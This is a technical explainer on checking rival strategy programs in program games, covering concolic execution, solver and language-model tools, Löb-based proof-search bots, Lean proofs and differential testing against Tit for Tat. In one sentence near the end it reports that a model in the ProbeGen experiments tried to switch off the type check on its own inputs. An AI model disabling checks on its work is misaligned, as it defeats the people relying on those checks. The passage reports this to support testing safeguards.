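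Code that a program assembles from strings and runs with `exec` is harder to analyze, because an engine that starts from the parsed source misses its branches. An engine that tracks values during a real run can follow the assembled code, but if its text depends on the other player's moves, one run covers only one version.

### Concolic execution and the tools for Python

Concolic execution combines concrete and symbolic execution by running the program on a real input while recording the conditions that input satisfies. On the trigger program it would go like this:

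1. Run the program on CCCCCCCC. It cooperates, and the engine records that the pattern was absent.
2. Reverse that condition and pass it to the solver, which returns DCCDDCDC.
3. Run the program on DCCDDCDC. It defects after a C, so the engine has found and confirmed a failure.
4. Continue reversing recorded conditions until none are left or the time runs out.

*CUTECat* (2024), which applies the method to computer programs that encode laws, explains that when the solver can't handle a condition, a concolic engine can continue the run with the real value it already has, while a purely symbolic engine gets stuck. Some paths may still remain unexplored. The engine executes the rival's code, so it needs the same sandbox as any other test.

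In Python, concolic engines usually replace each input with an object that holds both a real value and a formula. When the program uses a comparison of such objects in an `if`, the object records the condition. PyCT and CrossHair both work this way. To check the trigger program with CrossHair, a player could write:

```python
def reply(other_moves: str) -> str:
    """
    pre: len(other_moves) <= 9 and all(m in "CD" for m in other_moves)
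    post: __return__ == "C" or other_moves.endswith("D")
    """
    return trigger_program("", "", other_moves)
```

The `pre` line limits the inputs, and the `post` line states the rule the rival should obey. CrossHair looks for an input that breaks that rule. This short version works because the trigger program ignores its own past moves. For a rival that uses them, the function would have to replay the match round by round.

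Symbolic execution tools for Python are less mature than those for C. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* that CrossHair needs type annotations like those above and treats types it doesn't know as numbers or strings. Another tool, PyExSMT, can't handle classes, exceptions or calls to outside code. Neither tool could run on the real software projects in their study. Most game strategies use only short strings and counts, so they should suit these tools better, but no published test covers them.

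### What "no defection within 10 rounds" covers

If the engine follows every path and the solver rules out a defection on each, the result is a proof. The proof covers only the player's current source and histories of at most nine moves, and it depends on the engine's assumptions about how Python behaves. If the engine runs out of time or replaces an unknown with a specific value, it misses some cases and the result is not a proof.

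A proof may hold only up to the round limit it assumes. With a 20-move pattern, the trigger program never defects right after a C in a ten-round game, because the match ends before the pattern can occur. A proof of this would be correct for ten rounds but worthless for a hundred-round game.

If a deterministic rival plays only ten rounds, a proof adds nothing to running it on all 1,023 possible input histories. Symbolic execution becomes useful when there are too many histories to run.

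Some strategies can be checked without limiting the number of rounds. Tit for Tat has no loop and looks only at the opponent's last move, so a solver that handles strings of unknown length can prove for all rounds at once that it never defects after the opponent cooperates. Checking a rival that loops over the history usually requires either a limit or an extra argument that one more round changes nothing. Li, Meng and Duck (2025) explain in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution* that the widely used engine KLEE treats each repetition of a loop as a separate path, so it may never finish analysing a loop with no fixed end.

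### Language models that help the solver

ConcoLixir, a system by Chen and colleagues, adds a language model to PyCT. The model suggests inputs before the search starts, when the solver fails, and when new inputs stop reaching new code, but it never decides whether a path is possible. PyCT runs each suggested input, records the branch conditions it meets, and goes back to using the solver.

The table shows the average share of lines covered in three sets of Python functions. "Model only" means the researchers ran the model's initial suggestions without further search.

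| Functions tested | CrossHair | Solver only | Model only | ConcoLixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 written for the study | 44.0% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 93.2% |
| 22 from real projects | 20.5% | 57.0% | 61.9% | 72.2% |
| 75 from two libraries | 36.2% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 78.7% |

The model helped most where the solver was weak. On a function that uses regular expressions to find phone numbers and dates, coverage rose from 32% to 100%. Where the solver already covered everything, the model's suggestions could lower coverage by using up the limited number of attempts. Coverage of a function that calculates shipping rates fell from 100% to 87.5%. On the library functions, the model's initial suggestions alone produced nearly all the gain.

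The evaluation's 1,190 runs with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, cost $1.63 in total. At that price, a player can afford to try the solver first and call a model when the solver fails.

A model can also rewrite the program to make it easier for the solver to handle. In *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model found useful rewrites on small programs and wrote instructions that an agent could use to apply them to large ones. KLEE then analyzed the rewritten program, and the researchers ran the resulting inputs on the original.

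One example comes from libtiff, a library for reading images. A loop runs once for each entry in a file's directory, and the file gives the number of entries, which can be as high as 65,535. The test files were 300 bytes long, enough for at most 23 entries, so the agent replaced the unknown number with a fixed limit. This and a few other changes raised the number of lines covered in an hour from 1,251 to 1,660.

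Symbolon increased line coverage by an average factor of 3.69 across 32 projects and 16 ways of choosing which path to follow next. It also cut the average time per solver query by a factor of 123 and helped find 21 new bugs in the Linux kernel.

These rewrites may change what the program does. That is harmless when looking for a defection, because the player runs any history the engine finds against the original rival. But if the engine finds no defection in the rewritten rival, this proves nothing about the original unless the player also shows that the two are equivalent. Replacing the loop in `counting_rival` with `count` would keep them equivalent, but putting an arbitrary limit on the number of rounds would not.

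### Language models that replace the solver

Some systems have the model do the reasoning. Li and colleagues' tool, AutoExe, splits a program into paths as symbolic execution does, but leaves each path as ordinary code instead of translating it into a formula. In one example, a path assumes that *x* is at most *y* and then sets *z* to *x* times *y*. GPT-4 was asked whether *z* is always greater than *y*, and correctly answered no, because *z* equals *y* when *x* is 1.

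AutoExe also leaves out statements that can't affect the answer, and it can treat all repetitions of a loop as one case, so it always finishes. Li and colleagues report that splitting the task made models more accurate, especially small ones. They also call language models "approximate oracles", which sometimes give wrong answers.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Concolic Execution*, go further with ConcoLLMic, in which language models do most of the work of a concolic engine:

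1. A model adds lines to the program that report which parts have run.
2. The system runs the program on an input.
3. An agent chooses a branch that the run didn't take and describes what an input would need to reach it, in plain language, code or a formula.
4. Another agent looks for such an input. It can run Python code or call a conventional solver.
5. The system runs the program on the new input and keeps it if it reaches the intended lines or any other new code.

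In one test program, a bug appeared only if the computer could store at most 20 numbers between two inputs at their precision. A conventional engine would have needed hundreds of conditions to describe the loop that counts these numbers. The agent described the goal in a sentence, wrote a few lines of Python to step through the numbers, and found a suitable pair of inputs.

On eight C and C++ programs, ConcoLLMic, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, covered 115% to 233% more branches than four conventional engines and 81% more than the fuzzer AFL++. It also found 11 new bugs, of which KLEE found one and AFL++ found three. *Agentic Concolic Execution*, the project's web page, gives an average cost of about $0.21 per test case and a running time of about 4 hours, compared with 48 hours for KLEE and AFL++.

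In Luo and colleagues' paper, an agent replaced the memory-allocation function with one that failed on purpose, so that it could reach code that runs when the computer is out of memory. This is a clever way to test software, but if a rival defects only when memory allocation is made to fail, that is weak evidence of how it will play in the real match. A player using such an agent on a rival should let the agent choose only the history or source that the rival receives.

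ConcoLLMic also missed a bug that one of the KLEE variants found. ConcoLLMic's inputs had reached the faulty line, but its agents were looking for new lines to cover rather than values that would trigger a bug. An agent with the same goal would have no new lines to cover after running the one-line trigger program once, so the player should ask it to find a defection after cooperation instead of asking for coverage.

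Cottontail, another recent system, targets programs that read structured text such as XML, SQL or JSON. According to Chen and colleagues, it uses a language model on every condition to produce inputs that meet it and are also valid documents. Nobody has reported trying it in a one-shot game, but it could be useful there because the rival's input is itself a program, and a solver working character by character would mostly produce text that doesn't parse.

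### What a model can't guarantee

If any of these systems makes a wrong suggestion, running the rival exposes the error. A wrong claim that no input leads to a defection is far more dangerous, because it provides no input on which to run the rival. Wang and colleagues tested models on both kinds of task.

In one study, 14 models were given 509 recorded paths through solutions to programming problems and had to find an input that would follow each path exactly. The paths had 103 branches on average. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6%. Accuracy was mostly below 40% on paths with more than 50 branches, a length that a strategy looping over a hundred-round history would easily reach. In a sample of 50 failures by DeepSeek-R1, the most common cause was misunderstanding a library function, which is also a weakness of solvers.

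Ruling out a path was much harder. Six of the models were asked only whether a path was possible, and the best was right 60.7% of the time. Always answering "possible" would have scored 54%. Models that reasoned at length tended to reject paths that could occur, which in a program game would mean overlooking a defection. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably much better. Even so, a model's claim that a path is impossible is still a judgment, without the proof a solver can give within the limits of its analysis.

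### DupocBot, a program that looks for a proof

In program games, a program can make the same demand of its rival. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof that its rival will cooperate with it. It checks every proof up to a length of *k* symbols in a fixed logical system:

```python
def dupocbot(other_source):
    if proof_exists("the other program cooperates with me", max_length=k):
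        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The system can prove only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This makes it safer than FairBot, which sometimes cooperates with a defector.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. This is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to require a proof about a proof, and so on. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

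Let φ be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", and let □φ mean "φ has a proof". Anyone can see from the code that □φ implies φ, because if a proof exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. The logical system can prove this implication too. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "□φ implies φ" can also prove φ itself. Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument uses a specially constructed sentence ψ, which means "if ψ has a proof, then φ":

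1. Suppose ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove □ψ. From ψ and □ψ, it can prove φ. So □ψ implies □φ.
2. DupocBot's code shows that □φ implies φ. So □ψ implies φ.
3. This is exactly what ψ states, so the system has proved ψ.
4. The system can check this proof and so prove □ψ. By step 2, it can then prove φ.

An infinite chain of proofs isn't necessary. DupocBot considers only proofs of up to *k* symbols, so the finished proof must also fit within that limit. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it does for every *k* above some threshold, but they didn't calculate the threshold.

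The table shows how DupocBot fares against several opponents when *k* is large.

| Opponent | Opponent's rule | DupocBot's move | Opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | C | C |
| DefectBot | Always defects | D | D |
| DupocBot | Defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation | C | C |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection | D | C |
| CupodTrollBot | Defects if it proves that its opponent is CupodBot, otherwise cooperates | Unknown | C |

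The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot had been an open problem since 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D exchanged, and in their logical system, exchanging C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

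CupodTrollBot always cooperates with DupocBot, but only because it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and doesn't find one. DupocBot therefore needs a proof that this search fails, and it's not clear whether one fits within *k* symbols. Such proofs can't always be short. For example, a program might search for a proof that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so the search must fail and the program defects. A short proof that the search fails would also give a short proof that the program defects, which the search would have found.

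Whether DupocBot can find the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot is tied to an unsolved question in logic. For any given length, the proof system can prove that no proof up to that length leads to a contradiction, but nobody knows whether it can do this with a proof of about the same length.

DupocBot is a theoretical program that is impractical for tournaments because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Its search could finish in principle, but not in any reasonable time. Duclaux and colleagues determined its moves by proof rather than by running it.

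### Checking the proofs with Lean

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong by hand. A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. The 2022 paper that posed the CupodBot problem stated that DIMCID cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large *k* it defects against everyone. A proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

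The researchers wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long and contains some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, in about two months. About 96,000 of those lines are devoted to one result needed for the version of Löb's theorem with limited proof length.

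Eight programs make 36 possible pairings, counting each program against itself, and the proofs settle 34 of them. The other two, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot, depend on the same question about proof length that arises for CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved what happens in these two pairings under each possible answer.

The eight programs have equilibria in which both players always cooperate, whichever answer the open cases turn out to have. When programs could read each other's full source, every simulated population ended in full cooperation under one answer, and 95.9% did under the other.

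These results don't depend on the reliability of the Claude agents, because Lean's kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules, checks each proof and rejects any with an invalid step. An agent's mistakes along the way may waste time, but they don't make an accepted proof less valid. Lean does let an author leave a gap with `sorry` or add new assumptions, but Duclaux and colleagues report no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.

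The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. A reader still has to trust Lean and the logic library the project builds on, as well as ten definitions covering such things as the length of a proof and what it means for a program to play a move. Reading those definitions is far easier than checking the project's 159,000 lines.

A player could use Lean to judge a rival in the same way, by having a language model write the proof and letting the kernel check it. For a simple strategy, this can be very short. Here is Tit for Tat, with the history listed from newest to oldest, and a proof that it never defects right after the other player cooperated:

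```lean
inductive Move where
  | C
  | D

def titForTat : List Move → Move
  | []     => Move.C
  | m :: _ => m

theorem cooperates_after_C (earlier : List Move) :
    titForTat (Move.C :: earlier) = Move.C := rfl
```

The final `rfl` has Lean unfold the definition and check that both sides are the same. The theorem holds for every list of earlier moves, so it covers matches of any length. The corresponding statement for the trigger program is false, so the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

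The weak point is the translation, because the theorem is about a Lean program and the rival that plays the match is written in Python. If a language model translated the trigger program and left out the line with the pattern, Lean would accept a valid proof about plain Tit for Tat. Running both versions on the same histories can catch many such mistakes, but it would catch this one only if the histories included the pattern.

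## Comparing a rival with known cooperative strategies

A solver or a Lean proof establishes one property of a rival at a time, such as that it never defects right after the other player cooperated. A player who shows that a rival behaves exactly like Tit for Tat establishes all of Tit for Tat's properties at once, such as that it never outscores its opponent and never ends a match more than 5 points behind. The player can also easily work out the best reply, which in a ten-round match is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, earning 32 points.

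The comparison has five steps:

1. Choose a reference strategy that the rival seems to resemble.
2. Run both programs on the same histories of the other player's moves.
3. If their moves differ, shorten the history as far as possible while the difference remains.
4. Decide whether the difference matters. If it is harmless, choose a closer reference and start again.
5. If no difference appears, try to prove that the two programs are equivalent.

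Steps 2 and 3 are differential testing. The reference strategy supplies the expected move for every history, whereas fuzzing requires a rule that the rival should obey. Differential testing is mainly useful in repeated games, because a single run is enough to show what a deterministic rival does in a one-shot game.

### Choosing the reference

The player can usually pick a reference strategy by reading the rival's source. The Axelrod library, from which SPARC took its programs, has more than 200 strategies. If the source is too tangled for this, the player can compute the rival's fingerprint, a summary of how it plays against a standard set of opponents, and look for a library strategy with a similar fingerprint.

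The Axelrod library offers two kinds of fingerprint, described on the *Fingerprint* page of its documentation. The Ashlock fingerprint adds noise to a probe strategy, such as Tit for Tat. The noisy probe cooperates with probability *x*, defects with probability *y*, and otherwise makes its normal move, so at *x* = *y* = 0 a Tit for Tat probe plays plain Tit for Tat. (If *x* + *y* is 1 or more, the probe uses the opposite of its normal move, with adjusted probabilities.) The library plays the strategy being fingerprinted against the probe for many values of *x* and *y* and plots the average scores as a heat map.

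The transitive fingerprint records how often a strategy cooperates in each round against a series of opponents. By default, the opponents are 50 random players, each more likely to cooperate than the one before.

Two very different strategies can have the same fingerprint. Tsang (2010), in *The Parametrized Probabilistic Finite State Transducer Probe Game Player Fingerprint Model*, gives the example of Pavlov and Fortress-2. Both repeat their own last move if the other player cooperated and switch if the other player defected, but Pavlov starts by cooperating and Fortress-2 by defecting. Given the same moves from the other player, they always do the opposite of each other, so against a constant cooperator Pavlov cooperates forever and Fortress-2 defects forever. Yet their fingerprints match when computed from long-run average scores, because noise in the probe eventually wipes out the effect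 of the first move. Tsang separates them with a fingerprint that gives more weight to early rounds, though a player could also tell them apart by their first moves.

Fingerprints also rarely reveal triggers. An opponent that flips a coin for each move completes a given 20-move pattern in about one of every 50,000 matches of 40 rounds, so a trigger that depends on that pattern has almost no effect on the averages. A fingerprint can suggest which reference strategy the rival resembles, but it can't show that the two are equivalent.

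### Finding the shortest difference

Tit for Two Tats is a more forgiving version of Tit for Tat that defects only if the other player defected in both of the last two rounds. The table shows each program's next move after a few histories.

| Other player's moves so far | Tit for Tat | Tit for Two Tats | Trigger program (*k* = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | C |
| C | C | C | C |
| D | D | C | D |
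| DD | D | D | D |
| DDC | C | C | C |
| DCCDDCDC | C | C | D |

A single defection separates Tit for Tat from Tit for Two Tats. Separating Tit for Tat from the trigger program takes eight moves. The code below finds the shortest difference by trying short histories first:

```python
from itertools import product

def first_difference(rival, reference, max_length):
    for length in range(max_length + 1):
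        for moves in product("CD", repeat=length):
            history = "".join(moves)
            if reply(rival, history) != reply(reference, history):
                return history
    return None
```

`reply` runs a program through the history from the first round, so that the program receives its own earlier moves, and returns its next move. Both programs should receive the source that the player intends to submit, because the rival's moves might depend on it.

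For longer histories, the player has to sample, as in fuzzing, and then shrink any history on which the two programs' moves differ. The player first cuts everything after the first difference, then deletes earlier moves one at a time as long as the difference remains. For the trigger program, this leaves DCCDDCDC.

Programs that use random numbers need a different comparison. One program might cooperate when its random number is below 0.1 and another when it is above 0.9. They play the same strategy but can make different moves with the same seed, so the player has to compare how often each cooperates over many runs. If noise in the game sometimes flips a move, the test must also vary the rival's own past moves, since the rival may respond to its own mistakes.

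### How long the histories need to be

If both programs have limited memory, a player can prove that they are equivalent by testing histories up to a certain length. Each program can be described as a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has a move attached, and the other player's latest move determines the next state. Tit for Tat has two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Tit for Two Tats has three, which track whether the other player has defected zero, one, or at least two times in a row.

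*Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) states the classical result that if two automata with *m* and *n* states differ at all, they differ on some history of at most *m* + *n* − 2 moves. No smaller limit holds for every pair.

The limit comes from sorting the states of both automata into groups:

1. Put all *m* + *n* states together and divide them by the move attached to them. If every state has the same move, the programs never differ. Otherwise, there are two groups.
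2. Split a group whenever the same next move by the other player leads its states to different groups. States that separate in the first round of splitting behave differently within one move, those that separate in the second round within two moves, and so on.
3. Repeat until nothing splits. Each round adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so the splitting ends after at most *m* + *n* − 2 rounds.

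If the two starting states are still in the same group at the end, the programs are equivalent.

For Tit for Tat and a rival with at most 10 states, the limit is 2 + 10 − 2 = 10 moves. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories of that length, and playing through them also covers every shorter history. If the rival matches Tit for Tat on all of them, it plays identically to Tit for Tat in matches of any length.

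The eight-move trigger program has nine states, one for each number of pattern moves matched so far, from zero to eight, so it is within the limit. Of the 1,024 histories, 12 expose it. With *k* = 20 and a pattern that also starts with D, the program has 21 states. It passes all 1,024 tests because a ten-move history can't contain a 20-move pattern.

A player who knew that the rival had 21 states would have to test histories of 21 moves. Testing all of these, about 2.1 million, would take about 18 minutes at 0.53 milliseconds each, the time assumed earlier for fuzzing. With *k* = 40, the same method would need 2.2 trillion histories and take about 37 years.

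Tests can't show how many states a rival has, so the player has to work that out from the source. A program that looks only at the other player's last three moves is easy to check, because it has 15 possible inputs (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) and the player can run them all. A program with a counter is harder to check, because each value of the counter can add a state. A Tit for Tat that always defects in the last round of a hundred-round match needs almost 200 states to track both the round and the other player's last move. It passes every ten-move test, but one full-length match against a cooperator exposes it, so a few full-length matches are worth adding to the short histories.

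Very small automata are easy to identify completely. Tsang studied machines with at most two states that choose a move on each transition, so Tit for Tat needs only one state. Such machines can be written in 512 ways but produce only 296 different strategies. By the same grouping argument, running one on the eight possible three-move histories is enough to tell which of the 296 it plays.

When the number of states is too large or unclear, the player can give both programs to a solver and ask for a history on which their moves differ. If the solver proves none exists, the programs are equivalent.

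### Tit for Tat's tournament record

A player who knows that a rival is equivalent to Tit for Tat knows how it will behave, but not how well that behavior will do. Much of Tit for Tat's reputation comes from winning two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The programs from the first tournament are lost. The 63 strategies from the second survive in Fortran, an early programming language, but the final tournament code does not.

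In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the Fortran so that it would compile on modern computers, and connected it to the Axelrod library. This let them call the original functions instead of rewriting the strategies in Python and risking mistakes. They ran the tournament 25,000 times, with the payoffs used here and matches of 63 to 308 rounds.

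Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. A strategy by Otto Borufsen, which had originally finished third, won 31%, so Axelrod's tournament could easily have had a different winner with different random numbers. Borufsen's program mostly plays like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of a series of mutual defections and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random.

When the researchers then added one of 209 other strategies from the library, Tit for Tat won about 85% of the tournaments. When they added four at a time, it won about 75%. But when all 272 strategies played each other, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Automated training had produced most of the programs above it. Borufsen's program also beat Tit for Tat when each move had a 1% chance of flipping.

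In a 2025 blog post with the same title, Knight concludes that the original field suited Tit for Tat especially well and that generalizing from it is a mistake. So a player who identifies a rival as Tit for Tat knows what it will do, but still has to work out which program to submit.

Among the leading programs, the one whose rank changed most was Champion, a strategy named after its author, which fell from second place to 12th. It is meant to forgive a defection if the opponent has cooperated at least 60% of the time, so it counts the opponent's cooperations. The surviving code never sets this counter to zero. In the first match the counter effectively starts at zero, but in later matches it can keep its old total, which makes the new opponent look more cooperative than it is. A differential test that runs only one match could therefore miss the bug.

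Knight and colleagues fixed the error before running their tournaments. They don't know whether it affected Axelrod's results, because he may have run each match separately, which would have avoided it. Champion also dropped sharply when they replaced its Fortran code with a Python version based on Axelrod's description.

A rival with this kind of error, or one that deliberately counts its matches in a global variable, could play exactly like its reference in every test that starts a fresh process, then play differently in a tournament that reuses one process. Unless the organizer promises a fresh sandbox for every match, the player should also compare the two programs over several matches in a row within one process.

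### Judging equivalence by reading

A language model can also read two programs and say whether they are equivalent. This is harder than predicting one output, because the answer depends on every possible input. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs in four languages. Half the pairs were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%.

The best model, o3-mini, scored 78.0% overall. The Python pairs were solutions to programming contests, on average about as long as a SPARC strategy or shorter. On these, o3-mini scored 84.2% for pairs with different algorithms, 88.2% for pairs with renamed variables, and 83.2% for pairs with both. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped, and it lowered GPT-4o's overall score from 65.0% to 62.5%.

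When two programs looked very different, the models tended to call them inequivalent. On programs for graphics processors, o3-mini recognized 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. A player that mistakes equivalent programs for inequivalent ones loses a shortcut, which is less harmful than trusting a dangerous rival.

Models can make the opposite mistake when two programs look alike. Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, introduced a benchmark called CETBench to study this. In one part, they started with two identical copies of a correct Python program and made one to five small edits, such as reversing a comparison or swapping two statements. The edits changed what the program did in half of the cases. Another part used two different solutions to the same problem. The table shows how often each model gave the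 right answer after the edits.

| Model | Identical copies, edits changed behavior | Identical copies, edits kept behavior | Different solutions, edits kept behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.2% | 98.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.5% | 98.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 97.0% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 90.5% | 98.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0% | 90.5% | 54.8% |

The pairs in the first column are the closest to comparing Tit for Tat with a trigger program, which is Tit for Tat with a few small additions. Mistral 7B wrongly called almost all of these pairs equivalent. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, made the same mistake in 7% of cases and failed to recognize almost half of the equivalent pairs in the last column. Newer models probably do better. But every edit that changed a program's behavior also made it fail at least one of the problem's ordinary tests, and someone hiding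 a trigger would try to pass such tests. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often a model would notice a well-hidden trigger.

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Oza and colleagues read the models' explanations and found many cases in which a model correctly called two programs inequivalent but attributed this to a harmless difference in algorithms and missed the edit that had broken one of them. A player should therefore ask the model for a history on which the two programs make different moves, then run both programs on it.

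### Letting a model search for counterexamples

Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, built a system called ProbeGen that works in this way:

1. A model reads both programs and writes inputs on which they might differ. It can also write a short Python generator that produces many inputs at once.
2. The system runs both programs on these inputs.
3. If every output matches, the model sees the outputs and tries again.
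4. If an output differs, a second model decides whether the difference matters.

The researchers tested ProbeGen on about 10,000 Python solutions that language models had written for a set of programming problems. They had asked for varied solutions, sometimes telling the model to act as a "careless" or "tired" programmer. ProbeGen compared each solution with a correct one. It reported an important difference in 24.3% of the solutions that had passed the benchmark's own tests. After people checked a sample of these reports, the researchers lowered their estimate to 18.7%.

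As in fuzzing, a counterexample is conclusive because anyone can run both programs on it, but a failed search may mean only that the model didn't find an input on which they differ. ProbeGen and the benchmark's tests both accepted 33.6% of the solutions they could both check, but ProbeGen accepted another 5.9% that the tests showed to be wrong.

ProbeGen and random testing with Hypothesis missed different things. The researchers gave Hypothesis three minutes of processor time per solution. Of all the solutions that both methods could run, only ProbeGen found differences in 10.3%, and only Hypothesis found them in 13.7%, before any filtering. Many of the differences were unimportant, but the result is a good reason to use both methods on a rival.

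To measure how the chance of success depends on cost, the researchers ran a large search on 600 solutions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive model. The model made five separate attempts at the first turn, then five more from each attempt at each of the next four turns. A complete search takes 3,905 calls. The search found a counterexample for 449 of the solutions, and the researchers calculated how often smaller searches would have found one.

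Giving the model more turns with feedback helped more than giving it more attempts per turn, although a few separate attempts kept it from getting stuck on one idea. Starting with several attempts and reducing the number at each turn gave a 90% chance of success for about a quarter of the cost of using the same number throughout. For the main experiment, the researchers used three attempts at the first turn, two following each of those at the second, and one following each of the resulting six at each of the last two turns, for at most 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 calls.

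The 90% figure covers only solutions for which the very large search had found a counterexample. It excludes differences that even 3,905 calls would miss, probably including a trigger hidden behind a hash. A 20-move pattern in plain text should be easy to find because the model can copy it from the source, but nobody has published a test of ProbeGen on game strategies.

ProbeGen also takes far more compute than running ready-made tests, so Allamanis and Yin recommend using it only on programs that have already passed them. In a program game, the player can run the 1,024 ten-move histories first and call a model only if the rival matches the reference strategy on all of them. The player should also deny the model access to the code that checks its work, because in one of the experiments the model tried to switch off the type check on its inputs.

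### Differences that do no harm

Two programs can differ in ways that don't matter. In the ProbeGen experiments, some solutions differed only when the number of students was negative, and others returned the same list in a different order. Without the second model to filter out such cases, ProbeGen would have rejected about 43% of the solutions that passed the tests, instead of 24.3%. The filter also made mistakes, and people who checked the differences it marked as important agreed with it about 77% of the time.

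In program games, some differences between a rival and its reference are meaningless because they can't arise in a real match, so the player should discard them. For example, the two programs might respond differently to a lowercase "d", to a history longer than the match, or to a record of the rival's own moves that it could never have produced.

A difference that can occur in a match matters for its effect on the player's payoff. Unlike Tit for Tat, Tit for Two Tats cooperates after a single defection. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating therefore averages 4 points a round against Tit for Two Tats, compared with 2.5 against Tit for Tat. By contrast, the trigger lowers the score of a player who keeps cooperating by 3 points a round. A player can measure the effect by running the draft it plans to submit against both the rival and the reference and comparing its scores.

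A harmless difference doesn't show that the rest of the program is harmless. Suppose a rival plays Tit for Two Tats but also contains the eight-move trigger, DCCDDCDC. It first differs from Tit for Tat after a single D, and a search that stopped there would never reach the trigger. If the player switches the reference to Tit for Two Tats, the two programs agree after D, and the search continues until it reaches the trigger.

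## Choosing the order of checks, the budget and the stopping point

A player should start with the check that can answer the most questions for the least effort. In a one-shot game, that check is a single run of the rival's program on the player's own source code. In a repeated game, it is usually a comparison of the rival's program with Tit for Tat or another known strategy. The player can then use fuzzing and a solver for any questions that remain. Nobody has published a test of the whole procedure in program games, so the order below is based on results for the separate checks.

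### A procedure with a decision at each step

| Step | Result that ends the process | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the source and list every condition, import and suspected trigger | The player would submit the same program whatever the rival does | Turn each claim into one that a run can refute |
| 2. In a one-shot game, run the rival on the exact draft | A valid move from a deterministic rival | Use about 300 runs if it draws random numbers, and count a timeout as unknown |
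| 3. In a repeated game, run the rival and a reference strategy on every history of up to ten moves | The match has at most ten rounds, or the programs have so few states that these histories prove them equivalent | Shorten any difference, test whether it matters, and try a closer reference |
| 4. Fuzz the rival, taking some histories from likely matches | A repeatable defection on a history that the draft could produce, which means revising the draft | Note how many tests passed and move on |
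| 5. Give each unexplained condition to a solver, then to a model if the solver fails | The solver covers every path and finds no defection | Run any history it finds, and list the remaining conditions as unresolved |
| 6. Decide | | Submit the draft that does best against the behavior established so far |

Suppose the rival in a hundred-round game is the trigger program with a 40-move pattern. It matches Tit for Tat on all 1,024 ten-move histories. Testing a million random full-length histories would take about nine minutes at the speed assumed earlier, with about a 1 in 18,000 chance that any of them contains the pattern. But the model has already listed the condition in step 1, so the solver can work out the 40 moves and a single run can confirm them.

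If the draft is Tit for Tat, both programs cooperate in every round and the pattern never occurs, so the player doesn't have to treat this rival as an enemy. The trigger matters only if the player plans to submit a program that might play those 40 moves.

It is hard to know when to stop fuzzing. *DynamicsLLM* (2026) describes a rule for testing Android apps. A fast random tester runs until it has found nothing new for five minutes, then a slower language model takes five steps to get it unstuck, and the random tester takes over again. A game strategy is so small that fuzzing can probably stop after one minute without anything new, or after more than 100,000 histories.

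### When the checks disagree

If a model reads the rival's code and concludes that it never defects after cooperation, but a run records such a defection, the model is wrong unless the test was faulty. The player should replay the run in a fresh process to check for a fault, but shouldn't dismiss the defection because it fails to recur once. *SoK* (2026), a review of a bug-finding contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, describes a bug that caused a crash only on the second run. The organizers ran inputs 100 times by default, but systems that tried an input only once discarded correct findings.

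A clean test run does not rule out a trigger visible in the source, because the tests may have missed it. In the same review, two AI agents wrote fixes for security bugs. Experts examined the fixes that passed every automatic check and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. A suspected trigger should therefore stay on the list until the player knows which histories satisfy it or has proof that none do.

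The player should trust a solver's proof over a model's reading if the proof covers every path and the full length of the match. If the model still points to a line that seems to cause a defection, the player should check whether the solver's version of the program preserves that line. When two models' readings disagree, each model should give a history that would prove its reading right, and the player can run the program on both.

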